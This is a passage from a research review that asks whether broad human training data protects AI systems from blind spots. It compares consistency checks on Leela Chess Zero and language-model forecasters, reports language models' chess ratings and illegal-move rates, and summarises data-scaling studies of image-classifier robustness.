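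Human games also contain mistakes, and a network that learns to predict the moves will learn those too. The harm depends on whether different players make the same mistakes.

A network that always plays the most popular human move avoids mistakes that only a minority of players make, but it repeats every mistake that a majority make. Suppose a position has one winning move and one losing move, and 60% of players choose the winning one. If the network has learned these proportions correctly, it will play the winning move every time, even though 40% of the players it learned from chose wrong. If only 40% of players choose the winning move, the network will play the losing move every time.

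Hsueh and Ikeda use the first half of this argument to explain how Human SL plays. When it always chose its most likely move, it won between 83% and 98% of its games against three programs of about the rank it was imitating. When it chose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, it won only 25% to 39%. Always choosing the most likely move can therefore make a network play better than the people it learned from, but it could also leave the network with a blind spot wherever most of them share a misconception.

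Giving more weight to strong players' games might keep the variety and reduce the mistakes. *Tracking vs. Deciding* tests this on chess transformers that read a list of moves and have to work out where the pieces are. Giving more weight to higher-rated players improved the choice of moves, but too much weight made the network worse at tracking the board, even though its average error on held-out games was lower. The network evidently learned something from weaker players' games that the average error did not measure.

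The supply of human games is limited too. Zhang and colleagues found that Allie's performance depended mainly on the number of games available, and that doubling the size of the network made little difference. Developers can have an engine play as many more games as they can pay for, starting from any position they choose. If they want more human examples of a rare ring or fortress, they have to wait for somebody to play one or ask players to create them.

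Training on human positions labeled with engine evaluations, as in DeepMind's chess dataset, keeps the variety of human play without teaching the model human mistakes. But this data still lacks positions that people rarely reach, and the model also learns the labeling engine's errors.

Chess is a good place to measure the effect of training data directly. Monroe and colleagues used the same basic design for Maia-3, which learned from human games, and for a network in the engine Leela Chess Zero, which learned from self-play games. Both networks have policy and value outputs, but nobody seems to have run both on the Penrose positions, where AlphaZero's value output failed badly. The self-play network is larger and much stronger, so the fairest test would train two networks of equal size, one on each kind of data, and compare each one's errors on fortresses with its errors on ordinary positions.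 A much smaller gap in the human-trained network would be the first good evidence from a board game for the prediction.

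## One set of consistency tests on a chess engine and on language models

The experiments so far compared engines with other engines. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used the same method to test a self-play chess engine and several language models.

The method finds errors without an answer key. The tester asks related questions whose correct answers must fit together in a known way, then looks for answers that don't. If P is a relation between inputs, Q is the relation it forces on the true answers and f is the system, a consistent system satisfies

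P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

When P holds and Q fails, at least one answer is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. People can't reliably judge a superhuman engine's evaluations, but they can still use this check on them, because even a beginner knows that viewing the board from the other side doesn't change White's chances.

Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence than failing one. An engine that evaluated every position as a draw would pass every check, as would one that makes the same mistake each time. KataGo overrates rings wherever they are on the board, so rotating the board would probably not expose the problem. Consistency checks would probably also miss the error in an engine that evaluates every version of a Penrose fortress as a win.

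### Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero with 400 search nodes, or visits, per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the chance of a draw stays the same, changing the evaluation by 0.25 changes the chance of winning by 12.5 percentage points.

Three of the four checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. The fourth rotates or reflects the board, which is valid only in positions without pawns or castling, because pawns move in one direction. Such positions are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random, giving both sides the same four pieces. The last three columns show how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than the given amount.

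| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the only legal move | Master games | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | Master games | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Mirroring the board and swapping the colours | Master games | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Rotating or reflecting the board | Synthetic | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

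Large failures are rare, but 0.2% of 400,000 positions is about 800, all from ordinary human games that nobody had steered towards a trap. In one of them, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move lets White force checkmate.

The rate of large failures is three times as high on the synthetic positions as for recommended moves. The diagnosis could explain this gap, since such positions seldom arise in self-play, but the two tests also used different checks. For each synthetic board, the researchers tried all seven rotations and reflections and kept the largest difference, so each board had seven chances to fail. The average rate for a single rotation or reflection could be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.6%, and the lower end of that range is below the rate for recommended moves in human games.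 Separating the two effects would require running the rotation check on pawnless endings from real games.

The very low rate for swapped colours probably comes from Leela's design. Engines of this type usually encode the board from the side of the player to move, so the network receives almost the same input both times. The encoding does not do this for rotated boards, and ordinary games create little training pressure to learn that symmetry.

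More search removes most of the inconsistency. With a single node, which means using the network alone, the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of the recommended-move checks. This fell to 0.2% at 400 nodes and 0.03% at 3,200. Failures were more common when the test positions were chosen to expose them. At 1,600 nodes, random sampling found rotation failures above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions. A genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered the worst positions it had found raised this to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

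Such failures can occur without self-play. Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish with a hand-written evaluation function and enough search to match Leela's strength. It failed each check in some positions. Its failure rates are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports near-certain wins more readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes later tests in which Stockfish became much more consistent with deeper search.

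Leela's failures are not clearly a blind spot, because Fluri and colleagues identify no feature that the failing positions share.

### Forecasts and legal decisions in 2023

For language models, the researchers chose tasks in which the right answer is unknown or disputed. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events, using 380 questions with 1,220 variants in all.

Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and a 60% chance that they will hold half or fewer. One of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 70%, a violation of 0.3. Fluri and colleagues counted violations above 0.2 as strong.

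| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Four wordings of a question get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | For example, the 100 metres record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

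Randomness explains only a small part of GPT-3.5's inconsistency. Its answers differed strongly in 6% of cases when the same question was repeated four times in identical words, against about 30% when the question was paraphrased. Many of GPT-3.5's worst negation failures came from misreading the question, such as overlooking the word "not". GPT-4 read the negations correctly but still gave probabilities for a statement and its negation that didn't add up to 100%.

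The legal tests gave mixed results. One tested a classifier that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. The classifier was built on a language model pretrained on legal text. Rewording a random fact of the case rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the classifier weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

In the other test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then made each suspect's criminal record slightly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), its decisions favoured a worse record over a better one. Only ten of these were switches between yes and no, and the rest involved an undecided answer. Fluri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was more consistent here because each case contained only a few facts, so a simple rule was enough.

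### Newer forecasters

Those models are long out of date. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes today's best forecasting systems as competitive with human experts, so they are a better test of the prediction than GPT-4 was. But they are still inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it for the probabilities of 1,587 events and their opposites. The average squared gap between each pair's sum and 1 was 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points, although a minority of very large errors may account for much of that.

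In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in o1-mini, an early reasoning model, which failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite was enough to fail. This threshold was much stricter than the one from 2023, so the result doesn't mean that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4.

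*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at a model's stated probabilities. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's next-day return would be within one standard deviation below zero, and a 38.33% chance that it would be within one standard deviation above. It gave the two ranges combined an 81.67% chance, although the separate probabilities add up to 78.33%. Someone who bet a third of a unit on each range separately, and a third against the combination, would gain about 0.011 units whatever the return.

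Across 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked. The models' accuracy varied much less, though the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent. It gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so its remaining inconsistency wasn't mainly random. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made its answers less consistent.

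These tests mostly put each question in a separate conversation. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same pattern with questions about world events. For almost every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the sets of answers broke the rule when the questions were asked in separate conversations. When they were asked in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4.

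This may also explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models, since its checks compare the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes of the same event.

So the newer models can apply the rules of probability when they see the related questions together. Their separate answers are inconsistent because nothing forces two conversations to use the same estimate. Leela also evaluates each position without knowing about the related one, so separate conversations are the fairer comparison with the chess tests. But language models, unlike Leela, can remedy this by identifying the related questions and answering them together.

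### Whether fixing one check fixes the others

Adding one kind of ring of stones to KataGo's training didn't protect it from the next kind. Fixing one kind of inconsistency in a language model can also leave others in place. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its consistency with Bayes' rule didn't clearly improve.

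Paleka and colleagues automatically adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the contradictions that one check had found. This improved results on that check, but not reliably on the others, and it didn't make the forecasts more accurate. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model on forecasting questions, without targeting consistency, reduced violations by 15% overall but increased them by 46% on negation.

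Yuan and colleagues did better by training a second language model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise all the answers. This cut violations by 82% to 90% and reduced the forecasts' squared error by 9%. Without the written reasoning, accuracy improved by only about 3%. The training penalised violations of the same three kinds of rule used in the tests, so the result doesn't show that the model would respect other rules.

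### Comparing the engine with the language models

In the 2023 results, GPT-4's rate of inconsistency was 10.9% on the negation check, and Leela's was 0.2% for recommended moves. The roughly 50-fold difference doesn't measure their relative consistency, because the checks and their thresholds have different meanings. Even the four forecasting checks use different scales. The check for Bayes' rule takes a square root, so a difference of 0.04 between the two products reaches the threshold of 0.2.

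The measured error also depends on how the tester gets a probability from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an average negation error for Qwen3.8-27B of 0.293 when using the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer, and 0.122 when the model stated a number.

The systems also differ in strength. Leela was superhuman at chess, while Fluri and colleagues thought GPT-4 was probably a worse forecaster than people, so its failures may reflect general weakness. That objection largely doesn't apply to newer forecasters, but people also give probabilities that don't add up, as Andrews and Sarkar point out. A forecaster that contradicts itself across separate conversations makes a mistake that people also make, whereas a chess player who knows the rules wouldn't change their evaluation of a pawnless position because someone had rotated the board.

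The results rule out the strongest version of the prediction, that broad pretraining is enough to prevent simple contradictions. A lack of relevant text probably does not explain the negation failures, since human writing contains many negated sentences and explanations of probability. But it contains far fewer examples of one person forecasting both an event and its opposite, and that narrower gap may still contribute to the failures.

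Hu and colleagues come closer to giving both kinds of system the same test. They asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate chess positions before and after changes like those used on Leela. Five of the six answered without extended reasoning. GPT-5.1's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns, about the value of a bishop, for 73% of the pairs in which the board was reflected left to right, but for 3% of the pairs in which a pawnless board was rotated by 180 degrees. No model did better than 10.6% on the rotated boards.

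Out of 3,000 requests, the models declined to evaluate 355 of the original positions and 1,367 of the rotated ones. In 818 cases, they wrongly said that one side had more than one king. The White king stood on one of the two far ranks in 444 of the 500 rotated positions. This is unusual in recorded games, so the models may have declined partly because human text contains few such positions.

The models' failure got much worse when the same positions were rotated, which looks more like a blind spot than anything in the forecasting results does. But the models also evaluated ordinary chess positions poorly. Even the most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed from Stockfish by an average of 330 centipawns before any rotation or reflection.

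## Language models playing chess

Chess shows what language models gain from broad human data in a game that engines also play. The internet holds millions of recorded games, along with rulebooks, opening guides and commentary that explain the rules and strategy in words. Human text therefore covers chess far better than it covers most games. If broad pretraining prevents blind spots anywhere, chess should be one of the easier places to find the effect.

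### The model that played from game records

In September 2023, people experimenting with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct found it could play full games at roughly 1,800 Elo, better than about four in five players on Lichess. It is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives, so the experimenters gave it the record of the game so far and took its continuation as the next move. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) put its rating at about 1,750. The model also coped with strange openings, though it produced an illegal move in 16% of games. Nicholas Carlini, who connected it to a Lichess bot, thought it played like a human.

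Chat models did far worse. Maxim Saplin tested several of them, including GPT-4o, against an opponent that picked legal moves at random, and they won no games. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 19.5% of 1,000 puzzles and GPT-4o solved 50.1%. Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2% and gave illegal moves in 46.4%.

The format of the request may explain part of the gap. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes the blogger Dynomight's theory that turning the task into a conversation makes a model's moves much worse. A chat message asking for the best move looks unlike the game records in the training data. Dynomight got GPT-4o to play nearly as well as the older model by changing the prompt. If the theory is right, the chat models had learned more chess in pretraining than they showed, and their play depends on whether the training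 data covers the form of the question as well as the position.

The older model may also have been trained on more games, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this. OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training data included a collection of chess games filtered for players rated above 1,800. Such a collection improves coverage of chess in particular, so good play by a model trained on it is weak evidence that broad pretraining helps.

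### Models that reason before moving

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this made a large difference in chess. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested over 50 models in *LLM Chess*, mostly in 30-game matches against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or move. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Only o3 at medium reasoning effort won all 30 games. The models without reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by failing to give a valid instruction or a legal move within the allowed attempts.

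The best models then played Komodo's Dragon engine, which has adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3 at low effort reached 758 Elo on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the average player there.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in over 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, an early Maia network that imitates amateurs and has a Lichess rating of about 1600, and some lost even to an opponent that chose moves at random. The paper appeared in July 2026, but its models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

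Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) compares models with people. Its 100 puzzles each have a single best move and come from computer-generated games in which each side's first six moves were random. In December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five chess players each tried 20 of them. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, each solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%. With so few puzzles, a player's score could easily be off by ten percentage points. Models scored 5.4 points lower on the players' puzzles than on the full set, so those puzzles were slightly harder.

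Language models have improved a lot at chess since then. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess leaderboard in February 2026, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning used concepts such as pawn structure and king safety. These concepts are common in human writing about chess, so their use is a plausible benefit of broad pretraining, though it doesn't establish that the concepts determine the moves.

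Another public leaderboard has models play one another and engines with known Lichess ratings. In early December 2026 it included these results:

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2,243 | 2,038 to 2,449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1,996 | 1,895 to 2,096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 1,867 | 1,637 to 2,098 | 11 | 98.2% |
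| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1,643 | 1,545 to 1,741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Random mover | 400 (fixed) | | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 103 | −90 to 295 | 20 | 93.1% |

The leaderboard estimates GPT-6 Astra's rating at about 1,760 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which is the level of a decent club player and well short of a master. GPT-5.5 without reasoning ranks below the random mover, partly because illegal moves can lose a game and the random mover never makes one. No model without reasoning has overtaken gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is over three years old. Most of the recent progress in chess therefore comes from reasoning during the game, and pretraining on more text has not been enough.

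### Why the ratings differ so much

The same model can get very different ratings in different tests. In October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen) rated some of the models on the leaderboard by having each play 32 games against engines.

| Model | LLM Chess | Public leaderboard | Bhaskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 758 (low effort) | 1,334 | – |
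| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | – | 1,587 | 2,071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | – | 2,178 | 2,201 |

On yet another leaderboard, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rating of 1,869 in April.

Part of the difference comes from the opponents whose known ratings fix the scale. LLM Chess uses an engine with estimated Chess.com ratings, while the leaderboard and Bhaskar and colleagues use Lichess ratings, which tend to be higher. The choice of scale can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost 500 points between two tests on Lichess scales while Gemini gained 23. Chance may account for some of that gap, since each rating rests on a few dozen games or fewer.

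Ratings also depend heavily on reasoning effort. On the public leaderboard, GPT-5 is rated 201 at minimal effort and 1,085 at medium effort.

Kolasani and colleagues also examined the effect of the prompt. They changed one part of their test at a time and had two models play 30 more games against the random mover. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

| Version of the test | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
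|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, no need to ask | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board in standard chess notation | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

FEN, the notation in the third row, describes a position in one line of letters and numbers, while the standard version draws the board with chess symbols. Both contain the same arrangement of pieces, yet o4-mini scored over 20 points higher with FEN. Removing the list of legal moves hurt Grok 3 Mini and seemed to help o4-mini, though with so few games a difference of about ten points may be luck.

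This sensitivity to the prompt makes chess results a poor measure of blind spots. A model that fails in one format and succeeds in another has some of the knowledge it needs, so the failure is weak evidence about which positions it misjudges.

### Illegal moves

Tests also differ in how they treat illegal moves, and a small error rate per move adds up over a game. If a model has a 99.5% chance of giving a legal move on each turn, like GPT-6 Astra, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in 40 moves is

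1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

Claude Fable 5.2 makes legal moves 98.2% of the time, which gives it about a 52% chance of making at least one illegal move in 40 moves. Acher found an illegal move in 16% of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's games, which implies that about 99.6% of its moves were legal if a game lasts 40 moves. The leaderboard also lists 99.6% for that model.

GPT-6 Astra would therefore forfeit nearly one long game in five under a test that ends the game at the first illegal move. The public leaderboard allows one retry. If the second attempt were independent of the first, Astra would forfeit about one game in 1,000. But a model that has misread the board may well repeat the mistake. If half the retries failed, Astra would forfeit about one game in ten.

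Liu and colleagues gave most of their models a list of legal moves to choose from. Several still made illegal moves at high rates, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a misunderstanding of chess.

### Keeping track of the board

To play from a list of moves, a model has to work out where every piece now stands. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) contains 3,500 questions across 50 tasks, three of which test this skill. The model receives a starting position and up to 15 single moves, and must write the resulting position in FEN. Other tasks cover the legal moves of a piece, common tactical patterns, short combinations, the engine's evaluation of a position and the best comment on it. Wen and colleagues found persistent weaknesses in all five categories, from the basic rules to written commentary.

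A chess column in The Spectator describes such weaknesses in games between language models. Almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, a very popular opening, presumably because people write about it so much. The openings often made sense, but the overall standard was woeful, which the columnist blamed on a deficient mental model of the world. A language model can follow familiar opening moves without a reliable picture of the board, but it has little to guide it once the game moves past them.

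Losing track of the board only partly explains why language models play chess badly. Liu and colleagues showed models a position and asked them to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. The best reasoning models, including o3, did this almost perfectly, yet none of them beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates amateur players.

### A language model that reads the board through Leela

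Queen, a model that Bhaskar and colleagues built at Princeton, uses a chess engine's neural network to process the board position. It joins SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters, to a Leela Chess Zero network with 240 million. Extra layers let the language model use Leela's internal representation of each square as it generates text.

The researchers first trained these extra layers on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces can give check or where the pieces would stand after up to eight moves. The model then answered at least 96% of the questions in each category correctly. Next, they trained it on about 8,400 position explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1,782.

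In each of seven more rounds of training, Queen wrote explanations of the positions its three most promising moves would lead to. Another language model combined these into one explanation of the original position, and Queen trained on the result if Stockfish judged the recommended line to be an improvement. AlphaZero's network learns from its own search in a similar way. Queen's final rating was 2,697, close to the Lichess blitz rating of the median grandmaster (2,730).

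To measure Leela's contribution, the researchers trained an early version that instead received the board as a written list of pieces and squares. It had the same training questions and explanations, but its rating was 514, which their test gives to a model that loses all 32 games. The early version with Leela was rated 1,782, and it is the right comparison because the text-only version did not go through the seven later rounds. A version with Leela but without the training questions also scored 514, so the language model had to learn how to use Leela's description of the board.

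The written list contained every piece, so the text-only version did not fail for lack of information. Leela's network supplies a better representation of the board and whatever it learned about chess in training. Much of Queen's strength therefore comes from a network trained on self-play. Explanations from a large language model were not essential. When the researchers replaced them with template sentences built from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation features, the model reached 2,497 after three rounds, compared with 2,346 for the original.

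Queen would be a good model to test for blind spots because it combines broad language pretraining with strong chess play, though it might inherit Leela's mistakes. In positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time, so it doesn't simply copy Leela's preferences. But disagreement between good moves doesn't show whether the two share errors. Running both on the Penrose fortresses would be more informative.

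### Familiar positions and random ones

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, come closest to measuring the effect of coverage inside human data. They built three sets of 500 positions:

- **Familiar positions** had each occurred at least 1,000 times in Lichess's database of master games.
- **Less familiar positions** came from ten random legal moves by each side, and did not occur in the database.
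- **Random boards** had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received a position in FEN and had to name one move. With reasoning at its lowest setting, Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of the less familiar ones and 51.6% of the random boards. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. A length limit cut off 200 of Claude's 500 replies on the random boards, but without those, 54.3% of its moves were still illegal.

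The researchers also used Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum.

| System | Average loss, familiar positions | Average loss, random boards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 35 | 830 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 729 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 299 |
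| Leela Chess Zero, two seconds per position | 4 | 54 |

GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on each random board as on each familiar position, and still lost the equivalent of a bishop or knight per move.

On one of the random boards, White is in check. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ignored the check, so its move was illegal. With moderate reasoning, it captured the checking piece but gave up a winning position. Leela moved the king out of check, which was the best move.

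These results count against the argument in the first section that a model can learn a general rule from text and then apply it to unfamiliar cases. The rule that a player in check must get out of it appears many times in human text and is the same in every position, but these models did not apply it reliably despite their broad pretraining.

The size of the coverage effect is less certain, because the random boards are also harder. Scattered pieces attack each other more often than pieces in an opening, and when a player is in check most moves are illegal. A model that overlooked checks at a constant rate would make more illegal moves on the random boards even if it had seen many boards like them. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the sets differ in material and tactical character, and suggest matching positions by material and number of legal moves. They also have no human results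 on the same boards.

*Chess-World-Model* (2026) rules out unfamiliar moves as an explanation, though only for models trained to follow games move by move. These models tracked the board less well in random legal games than in human ones, yet every move in the random games appeared somewhere in their training data. The sequences and positions were unfamiliar, as with the chess-only transformer that Mészáros and colleagues tested on shuffled boards.

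The comparison with Leela goes against the prediction. Random boards are as foreign to self-play as they are to human games, yet Leela handled them far better than the language models did. But Leela had two seconds to search, and ordinary code supplied its legal moves, so it couldn't make an illegal one. A fairer test would give the language models a list of legal moves and more time to reason. Leela's losses on the random boards also varied widely, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 180, so it must have lost far more on a few positions. Nobody has reported whether those positions have anything in common, which they would need to for us to call them a blind spot.

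Most of the language models' failures don't meet the definition of a blind spot either, because the models are not otherwise strong at chess. GPT-5 at medium effort plays familiar openings well, but its leaderboard rating of 1,085 is far below that of an average club player. Its record looks more like the reverse of a blind spot, since it plays well in a small, well-documented class of positions and poorly in most others. These failures are therefore only partial evidence against the prediction. They show that broad pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable play in unfamiliar positions, but not whether a language model as strong as Leela would have more or fewer blind spots.

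The best models of late 2026 are closer to meeting the definition, but testing has not kept up with them. The maintainer of the public leaderboard predicts that language models would do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better than engines at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. Nobody seems to have tested this by training an adversary against a chess-playing language model, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

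## Image classifiers: how much robustness more training data buys

Image classifiers, which are networks that name what a picture shows, are a good place to test whether broad training data prevents blind spots. Researchers have measured the effect of training data more directly on classifiers than on engines or language models, because they can train many networks on different image collections and give them all the same test. People can easily tell what the test images show, so failures are easy to recognise.

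How much robustness more training data adds depends on how the test images are made. Some tests use natural changes, such as new cameras, settings or artistic styles. In others, an attacker searches for a small change that makes one particular network fail. The attack on KataGo was of this second kind, which is the harder test for the prediction.

### New styles and settings

The best evidence for the prediction comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million images and their captions from the web, whereas most earlier classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. On a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test, CLIP lost 6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet-trained networks.

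Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. They measured effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on the changed images minus the accuracy expected from an ImageNet-trained network that does equally well on ordinary images. For example, if ImageNet-trained networks that score 75% on ordinary images usually score 63% on the changed ones, a network that scores 75% and 69% on the same tests has an effective robustness of 6 points. Subtracting the expected accuracy removes the effect of general weakness, so the result is closer to a measure of blind spots.

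Fang and colleagues separately tested several differences between CLIP and earlier classifiers. To test the effect of captions, they found the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one network on the captions and another on the usual labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP. Next they trained a network on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, using mostly the images alone. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the changed images, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP network trained on the same photographs with captions. The size of the collection did not explain the gain either, since earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same. The researchers therefore credit the greater diversity of the source of CLIP's images.

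Those 2022 results leave open whether diversity helped in general or only because the web contains images like those in the tests. Two later papers seem to disagree. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own images do. The retrained networks lost little accuracy, which counts against the idea that CLIP did well simply because it had seen near-copies of the test images. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) looked at whole styles and concluded that CLIP does well on sketches and other artistic renditions largely because its training data contain such images.

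Both can be right, because removing the sketches closest to the test may leave plenty of others from which a network can still learn what sketches look like. Similarly, training AlphaZero on the Penrose fortresses helped it with positions much like those it had seen, but hardly helped with a new family of positions. CLIP's robustness is therefore a real benefit of broad data, and much of it probably arises because that data includes the styles used in the tests.

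### A thousandfold more images

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a paper for a NeurIPS workshop, compared 36 existing networks. Their training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers altered test images in six ways:

- random shifts in colour, contrast or brightness
- see-through patterns of circles and other simple shapes
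- see-through grids of nested polygons
- cutting out the main object and placing it on a black or noisy background
- noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions
- artistic versions of the objects, such as paintings and embroidery

The attack success rate here is the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong after the change. According to the abstract, it falls by 3.2% for each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4% for each tenfold increase in model size. The fitted equation shows that these are percentage points:

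attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

For 1.2 million images, this gives a rate of 36.3%. Each tenfold increase in images lowers the rate by 3.16 points, so a thousandfold increase lowers it by about 9.5 points, to 26.8%. If the 3.2% were a relative reduction, the rate would fall only to 32.9%.

Even 9.5 points may overstate the benefit of more data, because networks trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a gain of only 0.46 points, against 12.5 for model size. This estimate is fairly uncertain, since the 36 networks also differed in design and training method. Two of the networks, both from the MetaCLIP project, allow a cleaner comparison because they have almost the same design. The one trained on 400 million images had an average attack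 success rate of 27.1%, and the one trained on 2.5 billion had a rate of 24.3%.

| Basis of the estimate | Points per tenfold increase in data | Points per thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 networks, data alone | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| All 36 networks, allowing for model size | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| The two MetaCLIP networks | 3.5 | 10.6 |

If the trend holds, a thousandfold increase in training data might raise robustness by one to eleven points. The effect of model size may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger language models are not reliably more robust without safety training.

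The choice of images also mattered. The most robust network was the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. The best networks trained on 22 billion web images, about 155 times as many, were almost as robust. For the same number of training images, the fitted attack success rate was six to seven percentage points higher for networks trained on web collections than for the others.

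Filtering training data can also create gaps. One CLIP network was trained on two billion images that had passed a quality filter. Attacks with faint circles succeeded against it 15.0% of the time, compared with 23.2% for the smaller MetaCLIP network. With the most opaque circles, they succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for MetaCLIP. The researchers suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

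More data helped most with artistic styles and less with noise and blur. The researchers attribute this to large collections containing plenty of art but few noisy or blurred images. In another experiment, they retrained an older network on ImageNet with masks over half of the images. It learned to cope with rotated masks and polygons with more sides, but not with masks in new colours. Six people who tried the hardest masks still named over 93% of the objects correctly. As with KataGo and its rings, the network learned from examples of a problem but still failed on some variations that would make no difference to a person.

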